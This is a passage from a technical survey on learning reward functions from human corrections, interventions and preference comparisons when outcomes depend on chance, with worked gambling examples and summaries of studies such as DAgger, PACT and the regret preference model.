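Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, study agents that learn to copy an expert's actions. Suppose an agent picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Its first mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing useful and may err at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps, there are $T$ chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to $T$ mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$, compared with about $T\epsilon$ if one mistake didn't lead to others. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Randomness in the environment helps a little, since chance sometimes takes even an expert off the usual path.

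Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the agent visits:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.

The benefit depends on how well the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the states the agent itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the agent's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. If a mistake adds at most 2 to the total cost, the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.2. If the expert can't recover from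 a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

In tests on a kart-racing game with a track floating in space, an agent that learned only from a human expert's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the agent trained on ordinary demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so the data contained no example of getting over an obstacle from right next to it. Agents trained with DAgger got stuck this way during training and learned to get past the obstacles.

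In DAgger, luck affects which states the expert labels, but it need not affect the labels, because the action the expert recommends in a state doesn't depend on how the run later turns out.

### Copying the action or inferring the reward

DAgger produces a policy, not a reward function. Jiang and colleagues also copy the corrected action, although they do it through the agent's value estimates. Their training loss is

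$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^L,a)\right]-Q(s,a^L),$$

where $a^L$ is the labeller's action and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin $C$ for all others. The loss falls to zero only when the labeller's action beats every alternative by at least $C$. Suppose the labeller corrects "safe" to "gamble", the agent already has the right values of 0 and 0.5, and $C$ is 1. The loss is still 0.5, so training goes on widening the gap until it is twice its true size. The agent acts correctly, but we can no longer read its values as estimates of what the person wants.

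Inferring the reward takes more assumptions than copying the action, but what the agent learns can apply to new situations. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm closer to one table. A robot that infers the reason for the push will also move closer to a second table. Similarly, a learner that has inferred a win value of 11 can work out that betting on a coin that wins 48% of the time is worth 0.08, and accept the bet. A learner that has only copied the choices to bet with the fair coin and refuse the 45% coin has no way to decide.

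### Turning a correction into a likelihood

The simplest approach treats the correction as a near-optimal demonstration that starts in an unusual state. As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of each corrected action is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))$. For a longer correction, we multiply the probabilities of its steps. The agent's mistake and the chance events that led to the state don't affect the inference, because neither depends on the person's reward function.

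Suppose the agent holds the fair coin and plays safe, and the person says it should have bet. The learner initially considers a win equally likely to be worth 9, 11 or 13. With $\beta$ at 1, it updates just as it would after a demonstrated gamble. The probabilities become 21%, 34% and 45%, and the average estimate of a win rises from 11 to about 11.5.

A second approach claims less. It assumes only that the person prefers the corrected continuation to the agent's, and applies the logistic rule to the difference between their scores. Since both continuations start in the same state, the value of that state cancels when we subtract one return from the other:

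$$G_{\text{corrected}}-G_{\text{agent}}=\left(\sum A^*_{\text{corrected}}-\sum A^*_{\text{agent}}\right)+\left(\sum L_{\text{corrected}}-\sum L_{\text{agent}}\right).$$

Comparing the demonstration with the agent's own run from the same state is better than comparing two unrelated runs, where one may have started in a better position. For language models, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly pairs a correct chain of reasoning with one that is identical up to its first error. But sharing a starting state doesn't cancel the luck in the two returns, so the comparison includes chance from two runs instead of one.

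If we score each continuation by its expected return, the example gives the same answer as before. But if we score it by the return of the recorded run, we learn almost nothing from the correction about the value of a win, because the three candidates make nearly the same predictions. If the corrected run wins, all three predict with near certainty that the person will prefer it to 0, and if it loses, all three give that preference the same low probability.

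The result is worse if the value of a loss is also unknown. A person who rightly corrects "safe" to "gamble" will produce a losing run half the time, and that run will be labeled better than one that returned 0. The learner can explain this label only by raising its estimate of the value of a loss. With enough such corrections and no other evidence, it would value a loss above 0, and an agent trained on that reward would choose a guaranteed loss over the safe option.

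### Corrections that are better but not best

People often improve on what the agent did without finding the best alternative. Suppose the person corrects "safe" to a bet at half stakes, which wins 5.5 or loses 5. Its mean is 0.25, which is better than playing safe but worse than the full bet. A learner that treats this choice as optimal will infer that a win at full stakes is worth exactly 10, because at any other value either the full bet or the safe option would be better.

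Coactive learning, which Losey and colleagues compare to their own method, avoids this error by assuming only that the correction is an improvement. In the version by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the agent proposes the option $y_t$ that scores highest under its current reward weights $\theta_t$. The person returns an option $\bar y_t$ that is at least somewhat better, and the learner adds the difference in features:

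$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\phi(\bar y_t)-\phi(y_t).$$

Suppose a learner knows the value of a loss and currently values a win at 9, so it plays safe. The only feature whose weight it has to learn is the expected number of wins, which is 0.5 for a full bet and 0.25 for a half bet. A correction to the full bet raises its estimate to 9.5, and a correction to the half bet raises it to 9.25. The learner will start to bet once the estimate passes 10, which takes three corrections to the full bet or five to the half bet.

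We can also bound how much the agent loses while it learns. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true weights, and suppose that each correction achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement. For the half bet, $\alpha$ is one half. Starting from zero weights, each update raises $\theta^*\cdot\theta_t$ by the true value of the improvement, so after $T$ corrections this product is at least $\alpha$ times the agent's total shortfall. Meanwhile the weights can't grow quickly. The agent chose $y_t$ because it scored highest under $\theta_t$, so the update never points in the same direction as $\theta_t$, and the squared length of the weights grows by at most $4R^2$ at a time, where $R$ limits the length of the feature list. Putting these together gives

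$$\text{average shortfall}\le\frac{2R\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

Poor corrections therefore slow learning but don't stop it. The method also tolerates luck fairly well. If the learner counts actual wins instead of expected ones, each correction to the full bet adds either 1 or 0 to the estimate, which still averages 0.5. The update is linear in the features, so the noise has mean zero, and the bound still holds for the expected shortfall. This works only if nobody filters the corrections by outcome, because if we threw away the ones that lost, every remaining correction would add 1.

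### What a push reveals

When a person pushes a robot arm, most controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return to the original plan afterwards. Bajcsy and co-authors proposed in 2017 that the robot should treat it as evidence about the task, and Losey and colleagues develop the idea. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of task features, such as the angle of a coffee mug and its height above the table, minus a cost for effort. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a push $u$ is then proportional to

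$$\exp\left(\beta\left[\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_u)-\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2\right]\right),$$

where $\Phi(\xi_u)$ lists the total features of the trajectory that follows the push and $\lambda$ sets the cost of effort. A rational person pushes only if the improvement is worth the effort. For example, if switching our agent from "safe" to "gamble" takes effort worth 0.2, someone who does it must value a win at 10.4 or more, instead of just 10.

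Computing the best response to such evidence exactly is too slow for a moving robot, so they derive an approximate update that runs in real time. In simulations, the approximation did almost as well as the full solution. They also ran two user studies with a seven-jointed robot arm that started each task with the wrong objective. In the first, participants taught the arm the task by pushing it, and they preferred arms that learned from pushes.

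The second study addressed what the researchers call unintended learning. A person who pushes a mug lower may also tilt it, and a robot that learns from every change will infer that the person wanted the tilt. The researchers therefore tested a version that updates only the feature that best matches the push, which assumes that people correct one thing at a time. Their model of the arm is also deterministic, so the robot can predict what each push will lead to, and the studies don't show how well the method works when outcomes depend partly on chance.

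*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity by letting the person move objects instead of the robot. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table edge and changes its posture, so the correction doesn't show which change mattered. If the robot's motion stays fixed and the person moves the laptop until that motion is acceptable, only the laptop's position can explain the improvement. The researchers trained models on these edits by requiring the learned cost to fall along each one.

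In one test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood next to the laptop. No model could learn from robot corrections that the laptop was the object to avoid. After edits that moved only the laptop, a model with hand-built relations between the gripper and each object learned roughly the right region to avoid. Two graph neural networks, which had to learn the relations themselves, learned too wide a region. The graph networks did better on a task where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers made all the edits themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds. They have not yet studied whether ordinary users would make such clean edits, or would choose to edit the scene at all.

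Edits could be especially useful where chance is involved. With our agent, the person could keep the decision to bet and instead raise the coin's chance of winning until the bet was just acceptable. As with demonstrations at different odds, that break-even chance would reveal the value of a win. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits at the boundary of what is acceptable could reveal how much a preference is worth, but leave this for future work.

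### When people take over, and when they don't

The moment of an intervention is also evidence. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a method called MILE that models the decision to take over. The person compares the action they would choose with the one they expect from the robot, and takes over if the difference in value is large enough to justify the effort:

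$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[F\left(\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\right]-c\right)\right].$$

Here $a$ is the person's preferred action, $a'$ is the action they expect the robot to take, $c$ is the cost of stepping in, and $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. The formula uses expected values, not outcomes, so later luck doesn't affect it.

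The same formula gives the probability that a watching person does nothing. Suppose the person expects our agent to play safe, and stepping in costs 1. If a win is worth 9, the person also prefers to play safe, and the model gives a 16% chance of a needless takeover. If a win is worth 11 or 13, the chance is 31% or 69%. Starting again from equal probabilities, the learner ends up with:

| Evidence | Win worth 9 | Win worth 11 | Win worth 13 | Average estimate |
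|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person takes over | 13.7% | 26.6% | 59.7% | 11.9 |
| Person watches and does nothing | 45.7% | 37.6% | 16.8% | 10.4 |
| Person does nothing, but was watching only half the time | 38.0% | 34.9% | 27.0% | 10.8 |

In this example, a lack of intervention is weaker evidence than a takeover, and it is even weaker if the person may have been looking elsewhere. A learner that assumes the person is always watching will count inattention as approval.

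*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether the timing of corrections helps in practice. It used recordings of 120 people who each supervised a robot arm for about an hour as it placed shaped blocks into holes of matching colours. Participants could grab the arm at any time, and did so in 3,585 of 7,435 runs. They believed the robot was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, some deliberately wrong, and everyone received the full bonus.

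The researchers first trained a model to predict takeovers from seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. This model was more accurate than one that used only the optimality of the path, the feature earlier work had mostly relied on. They then tried to infer where the person wanted the block to go. At the start of a correction, combining its timing with the position and direction of the first movement worked better than using either alone, as long as they left out takeovers in the last tenth of the run. When they included those takeovers, adding the timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

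Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same recordings to learn a value function, and turned each correction into pairs of better and worse behaviour. Some pairs compare the corrected motion with the robot's plan, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. Others come from the time before the takeover, and assume either that the value of the robot's state fell steadily until the person stepped in, or that it first rose to a peak and then fell. The researchers measured how far the inferred distribution of goals was from the true one, and how well the learned values predicted the seconds left until a takeover. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

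| Pairs used for training | Error in inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicted takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion over plan, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected motion over plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls until the takeover | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The figures come from while the researchers were still choosing between designs. In the final comparison, a model that combined the second and third kinds of pair did well on both tasks, but it was not significantly better on either than the best model using a single kind. The learned values worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. These results are good evidence that corrections carry information about behavior both before and after the takeover. But the training also used the true goal positions, so the experiment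 doesn't show that corrections alone would be enough. The researchers also did not use the learned values to control a robot.

Chance complicates the assumption that value falls before a takeover. Rearranging the luck term from earlier gives

$$V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)=A^*(s_t,a_t)+L_t-r_t,$$

so value can drop because of a bad action, because of bad luck, or because the agent has just collected a reward. If the robot drops a block through no fault of its own, the new state really is worse, and a learner that ranks states can safely use the pair. The mistake would be to conclude that the action before the drop was a bad one.

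### When the person rescues a run

Interventions also create a problem for agents that learn from the final result. If a person takes over and completes the task, the run counts as a success, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives some of the credit to the agent's bad actions before the takeover. Like good luck, the rescue makes a poor decision look better than it was.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this credit in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, PACT, uses 20 demonstrations to train a model that estimates how much of the task is complete. A drop in estimated progress before a takeover marks the start of a suspect segment. At the takeover, PACT assumes the person's action is better than the one the robot would have taken. If the robot's value estimates disagree with this assumption, PACT subtracts the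 disagreement from the training targets in the suspect segment, with the largest reductions near its end. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's action.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT raised average success to 82.5%, from 58.0% with the earlier method HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. Success rose most on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, from 10.0% to 62.5%. On one task, removing the adjusted targets cut success from 90% to 60%, and removing the direct training towards the person's action cut it to 80%.

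PACT corrects value estimates in tasks where the reward, success or failure, is already known, so it does not infer a reward function. It also relies on steady progress. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive or uneven tasks can mislead the progress model. Bad luck could also mislead it in a random environment. The model would not distinguish a robot that lost progress through an accident from one that made a mistake, and PACT could then penalise sound actions.

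### Are corrections better than other feedback?

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared corrections with five other kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, descriptions of groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. They simulated all six in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving, with 10,000 pieces of feedback for each kind. They trained a reward model on each set and used the learned rewards to train agents.

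No kind of feedback was best in every task. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, although the researchers note that they would be hard to collect from people, and demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than the others did, but how closely a reward matched poorly predicted how well the agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, for example, agents came close to expert performance with learned rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one.

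The researchers generated corrections in a way that would select for luck in a random environment. They reset the simulator to the start of a segment, let several expert policies continue from there, took the run with the highest return, and kept it only if it beat the original. Suppose four experts faced our gamble and all correctly bet. If the agent had bet and lost, at least one expert would win in 15 cases out of 16, and the data would record a correction to a decision that was already right. If the agent had bet and won, no expert could do better and there would be no correction. The filter does little harm in tasks with little randomness, which is how Metz and colleagues describe their walking robots.

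Their results also come from feedback generated by trained policies, with simple artificial noise added. The results cast doubt on the common view that comparisons are the best kind of feedback, but they don't show which kind people give most accurately or with the least effort.

### Bad corrections, missing features and tired people

A correction shows a good way out of a bad situation, which may be far from the person's ideal. Someone who plays safe with the 45% coin has not shown that safe is best in general, but a learner that doesn't account for how the situation arose will infer that it is. People also misjudge when to step in. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A model that explains every takeover by the value of the robot's action would be wrong about these cases.

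Jiang and colleagues compensate for unreliable correctors by combining corrected actions with a proxy reward, a rough reward function that a designer writes by hand. They argue that the two are likely to be wrong in different states, so each can make up for some of the other's errors. In their experiments on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, the combination overcame several kinds of flawed corrections. It would help less if the designer and the labeller shared a misconception, for example about the odds of a bet.

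More corrections don't help when the person cares about something that the reward model leaves out. Suppose someone stops our agent from betting because they object to gambling, whatever the odds. A learner whose reward model includes only wins and losses will infer that the person places little value on winning, and will then undervalue the prize even when no gambling is involved. Wang and colleagues describe a partial solution by Bobu and co-authors, who give each correction less weight if none of the robot's current hypotheses explains it well. This reduces the effect of misread corrections, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person objected to.

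All these methods also take up people's time. DAgger needs a person to give the right action in every state the agent visits, which came to about 1,000 answers per lap in the kart game. Interventions need fewer answers, but someone has to watch the whole time, and with PACT people still controlled the robot for almost a third of the training steps. Jiang and colleagues reduce the work by letting labellers choose which states to correct. The agent also has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them, which can be dangerous with a real robot. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual robot partly so that people can place it in risky situations without breaking anything.

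## What can be inferred when people compare trajectories by how they turned out?

Comparing two recordings is easier than correcting one, because the person only has to say which is better and needn't know what the agent should have done. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach behaviour that would be hard to demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In their experiments on standard tasks, contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. But when outcomes depend partly on chance, people's answers may reflect that chance as well as what they want.

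### The partial return model

To learn from comparisons, a system needs a preference model, a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one segment to another, given a reward function. The most common model applies the logistic rule to each segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, and ignores what happens before and after it.

Researchers at first asked people to compare whole trajectories, for which the partial return is the return. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) traces the switch to short clips to Christiano and colleagues, who also replaced hand-coded features with a neural network. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, in less than ten times the human time. According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all later work, including influential work on language models,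 kept the partial return formula.

Whether people compare trajectories by how they turned out is an empirical question. Even if they do, what we can learn from their comparisons depends on the noise in their answers and on the reward model's inputs.

### When luck does no harm

Luck causes no trouble if the reward function can give different outcomes different rewards, the recording shows which outcome occurred, and the judge's noise is exactly logistic. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every possible step. They compare a one-step segment with an empty one, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability $P$, then

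$$r(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

When a judge with $\beta = 0.1$ compares recordings of our gamble with the safe option, they prefer a winning run to safe 75.0% of the time and a losing run 26.9% of the time. Dividing the log-odds, 1.1 and −1.0, by 0.1 gives the correct rewards of +11 and −10. The learner can then average these rewards using the coin's odds, so it doesn't matter how many of the recorded gambles won. Even $\beta$ isn't needed to work out that the gamble is worth taking, because the ratio of the two rewards is enough.

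The learner can infer the size of a reward difference only from how often the judge makes mistakes. At $\beta = 1$, the judge would wrongly prefer the safe option to a winning run only about once in 60,000 comparisons, so the learner would need a huge dataset to estimate that rate. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 4,200 comparisons of each kind before the gamble's estimated advantage is two standard errors above zero.

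Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a judge with $\beta$ at 1 also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the learner doesn't account for the random answers. The judge prefers winning runs about 95% of the time and losing runs about 5% of the time, so the learner infers rewards of roughly +2.94 and −2.94. It would infer almost the same numbers if a win were worth 40, so it would refuse a one-in-four chance of winning 40, even though that bet gains 2.5 on average.

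The result also requires some pairs to contain segments of different lengths. If the two segments in a pair always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes both partial returns equally, so people's answers stay the same. The constant can still change the agent's behavior. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the agent will then avoid the goal for as long as it can. They suggest including segments that end early and setting the reward after the end to zero, although this assumes that people see no value in whatever the agent could do next.

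### Noiseless judgements give only an order

The safe-or-gamble example comes from a proof by Knox and colleagues about a judge who makes no mistakes. There are three possible recordings: safe, a gamble that won and a gamble that lost. A judge who always picks the higher partial return gives the same answers whether a win is worth 9 or 11:

| | Win worth 9 | Win worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Won or safe? | Won | Won |
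| Safe or lost? | Safe | Safe |
| Won or lost? | Won | Won |
| Gamble's mean reward | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Best action | Safe | Gamble |

Both reward functions fit an unlimited dataset perfectly, but they make opposite actions optimal. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited feedback generated by it determines which policies are optimal. The noiseless partial return model is therefore not identifiable.

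Economists call a scale ordinal if it only ranks outcomes, and cardinal if it also shows how large the gaps between them are. Choosing between safe and the gamble takes cardinal information, because we need to know whether a win is further above 0 than a loss is below it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that we can get this information from a rational person's preferences between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues apply this theorem to lotteries over trajectories, and find that such preferences determine the return up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, neither of which affects any decision. For example, if a judge prefers the coin toss itself to a sure 0, we can infer that a win is worth more than 10, which we couldn't infer from any ranking of the three recordings.

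Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of feedback contain enough information to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons of trajectories are an exception, because they only rank the trajectories, and a ranking is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random.

Knox and colleagues argue that the proof matters even though real judges make mistakes, because the noise in the formula is supposed to represent human error, and a learner should not depend on people making errors of one exact mathematical form. It would also be strange for the data to become less useful as judges became more careful. The regret model they propose instead is identifiable with or without noise.

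They also tested the problem in simulated 5×5 grids. Each grid had one safe exit worth +50 and one, two or seven risky exits, which paid a high or a low reward with equal chance. Every other move cost 1. The researchers simulated judges who compared 3,000 pairs of three-step segments by partial return, with and without logistic noise. They then learned a reward function from the answers and checked how well an agent that optimised it performed. The last two columns show in how many of ten grids the agent did nearly as well as possible:

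| Risky exit pays | Mean | Noiseless judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 |
| +1000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| +100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 |
| +100 or −1000 | −450 | 0 | 10 |

The successes in the first and third rows are not surprising. When the risky exit gives +1 or −50, both outcomes are worse than the safe exit, so ranking the outcomes is enough to identify the better exit. When it gives +100 or −1, its mean is almost the same as the safe exit's, so choosing the wrong exit lowers the expected return only slightly. The size of the rewards matters in the other two rows, where the partial return model failed in three of the four tests. Agents trained with the regret model on answers generated by regret did well in every grid.

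Noise probably didn't help in the second row because the rewards differed by 50 or more. With $\beta$ at 1, a logistic judge almost never errs on differences that large, so its answers would be nearly the same as a noiseless judge's. But the differences in the fourth row are just as large, so this doesn't explain why the noisy judge's answers were good enough there.

### When the reward model can't see the outcome

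So far the learner could give a win and a loss different rewards. Many systems use a narrower reward function that depends only on the state and the action, as in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. This is harmless if the outcome shows up in the next state and the segment continues for another step, because the model can attach the reward to that step. If the segment ends first, or the outcome never appears in the data, the model has to give every gamble the same reward, $u$, whether it won or lost.

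The judge still sees the result, and prefers winning gambles to the safe option and safe to losing ones. Let $p$ be the chance of winning, $w$ and $l$ the values of a win and a loss, and $F(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ the logistic curve. The share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the gamble to a sure 0, and the value that the learner infers from that share, are

$$q=p\,F(\beta w)+(1-p)\,F(\beta l),\qquad u=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

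Suppose a win is worth 1,000 and a loss is worth −10, the two are equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The gamble's mean is 495. The judge prefers a winning run to doing nothing almost every time, and prefers a losing run with probability $F(-10)$, or 0.0000454. So $q$ is $0.5+0.5\times 0.0000454=0.5000227$, and $u$ is about 0.0001. If the chance of winning is 40% instead, the mean is 394, but $q$ falls to about 0.40003. Then $u$ is $\ln(0.40003/0.59997)$, or about −0.405, so the learner concludes that the gamble is worse than doing nothing.

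| Chance of winning | Win | Loss | True mean | Judge prefers gamble | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +11 | −10 | 0.5 | 50.001% | 0.00006 |
| 50% | +1000 | −10 | 495 | 50.002% | 0.00009 |
| 40% | +1000 | −10 | 394 | 40.003% | −0.405 |
| 90% | +1 | −100 | −9.1 | 65.8% | +0.65 |

The last row may be the most worrying, because the bet usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot, yet the learner rates it as a good bet.

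These errors arise because the logistic curve flattens. A judge can't prefer a run more than 100% of the time, so a win of 1,000 counts for hardly more than a win of 11. When both outcomes are large compared with the judge's noise, $u$ is close to $\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta$, which depends on the chance of winning but not on the prize. More data only brings the learner closer to the wrong value. In the case with a mean of 495, $u$ has the right sign, but it would take nearly 500 million comparisons to put the estimate one standard error from zero.

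The learner would do better with a less reliable judge. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the curve is almost straight over this range of rewards, so the learner infers 465 for the bet worth 495 and 368 for the bet worth 394.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when people's answers are affected by information the learner can't see (here, how the coin landed), standard preference learning ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the others.

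The Borda count depends on which other options are in the data. When people compare only safe with the 40% chance of winning 1,000, safe wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks first. Adding a sure reward of 5 moves the gamble above safe if people compare every pair equally often. The gamble wins about 40% of its comparisons with either alternative. Safe still wins 60% against the gamble but almost none against the sure 5, so it averages about 30%.

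The remedy is to include the outcome in the reward model's input. Skalse and colleagues point out that we can always rewrite a task so that extra states record what happened and the reward depends only on states and actions. But this helps only if the data include those extra states.

### Counting wins instead of averaging rewards

Some methods compare policies directly instead of inferring a reward function. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues prefer one policy to another if a run of the first is more likely to beat a run of the second than to lose to it. They have good reason to avoid rewards, since one of their applications is medical treatment, where it is hard to say what number should represent a patient's death. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) describes this rule for comparing policies as the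 basis of most work on reinforcement learning from preferences.

The rule uses only the order of outcomes, so it can rank options differently than their means would. It ranks safe above the 40% chance of winning 1,000, because safe wins 60% of the time. It ranks safe and our original gamble as equal, because each beats the other half the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' algorithm estimates these win rates from sample runs, and the number of runs it needs grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For safe and our original gamble, $\Delta$ is zero, so no number of runs would be enough. The algorithm's guarantee excludes such ties, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues expect to be very rare in practice.

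The rule can also go round in circles. Call the 40% chance of +1,000 against −10 the long shot, and add a small bet that gives +1 with a 60% chance and −20 otherwise. Then:

- Safe beats the long shot 60% of the time.
- The long shot beats the small bet 64% of the time, because it wins whenever it pays 1,000 and also when it loses 10 and the small bet loses 20.
- The small bet beats safe 60% of the time.

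So every option loses to another, and the rule has no best option, although the means are 0, 394 and −7.4.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues use voting theory to handle cycles. They rank policies by how many others each one beats, and prove that the top of this ranking contains the policies in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. In our example each option beats exactly one other, so all three tie and the Smith set contains all of them. Another remedy is to choose among policies at random. Under certain continuity conditions, there is always a random mixture that wins against any policy at least as often as it loses. Here the mixture plays safe 41% of the time and takes each bet 29% of the time. Its mean is about 114, compared with 394 for always taking the long shot.

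The two rules agree in many cases. For example, Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that they give the same ranking when returns follow normal distributions, because those are symmetric around the mean. In simulations with such distributions, their method needed fewer sample runs than one that estimated means, and was usually at least as accurate. Counting wins is most misleading when returns are very lopsided, as with rare disasters or jackpots.

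### Long trajectories in place of lotteries

If comparisons of single outcomes reveal only the order of people's preferences, we could ask people to compare lotteries instead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this isn't necessary, because a long trajectory can replace a lottery. An outcome with a 50% chance in the lottery can take up half of the trajectory.

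The idea works well in our example if the agent can gamble more than once. We can show the judge one run with a win and a loss, and another in which the agent plays safe twice. The first run returns +1 if a win is worth 11 and −1 if it is worth 9, so we can learn which value is correct from a single noiseless answer, but not from unlimited comparisons of one-step runs. To find out whether a bet with a 48% chance of winning is worthwhile, we can compare a run of 12 wins and 13 losses with one in which the agent plays safe 25 times. The judge still only ranks runs, but the ranking now depends on how much each outcome is worth.

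Marklund and Van Roy prove this even if the noise is not logistic, assuming only that the person picks the better trajectory more than half the time in every pair and that every pair appears in the data arbitrarily many times. If the noise is logistic, short trajectories are enough. Their theorem also allows people to take into account what they expect to happen after the trajectory ends. Partial return is the special case in which they expect nothing more.

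Knox and colleagues simulated comparisons of segments from 1 to 20 steps long in 30 deterministic grid worlds. Longer segments clearly improved the rewards learned from noiseless comparisons of partial returns, and helped somewhat less when the comparisons were noisy. But the simulated judge added up as many as 20 rewards without error, which a person watching a video might not manage.

The argument also requires trajectories that contain the right mixture of outcomes. In Knox and colleagues' proof, the task ends after one choice, so no real run contains both a win and a loss. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment could never produce, so applying it to this task would require a person to judge imaginary runs.

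When some outcomes are rare, people have to compare very long runs. To learn whether they think a small regular gain justifies a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, we would have to show them runs of about a thousand rounds with one disaster in them. A learner restricted to short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, would have to rely on the noise in people's comparisons having the right form.

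Finally, Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person's preferences between lotteries depend only on expected reward, so that a 50% chance of something is as good as having it half the time. This assumption excludes people who would refuse a single coin toss that wins 11 or loses 10 but accept a hundred such tosses. Such a person would prefer a long run with equal numbers of wins and losses to playing safe, and a learner would correctly infer that a win adds more reward for them than a loss takes away. The learner would then accept a single toss on their behalf, even though they would have refused it.

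## What can be inferred when people judge decisions, or the position a trajectory ends in?

A short clip may leave out the most important consequence of an agent's actions. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip starts but ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

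That preference could be because the second driver made better decisions, or because the second car ended up in a better position than it started in. Without chance, these reasons are equivalent, but when outcomes are partly luck, they can lead to opposite preferences.

### Three scores that look beyond the clip

The regret of a segment $\sigma$ adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

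$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

It is zero if every action was a best one and positive otherwise. A person who judges decisions prefers the segment with less regret.

The change in expected return compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment with its prospects at the start, and adds the rewards in between:

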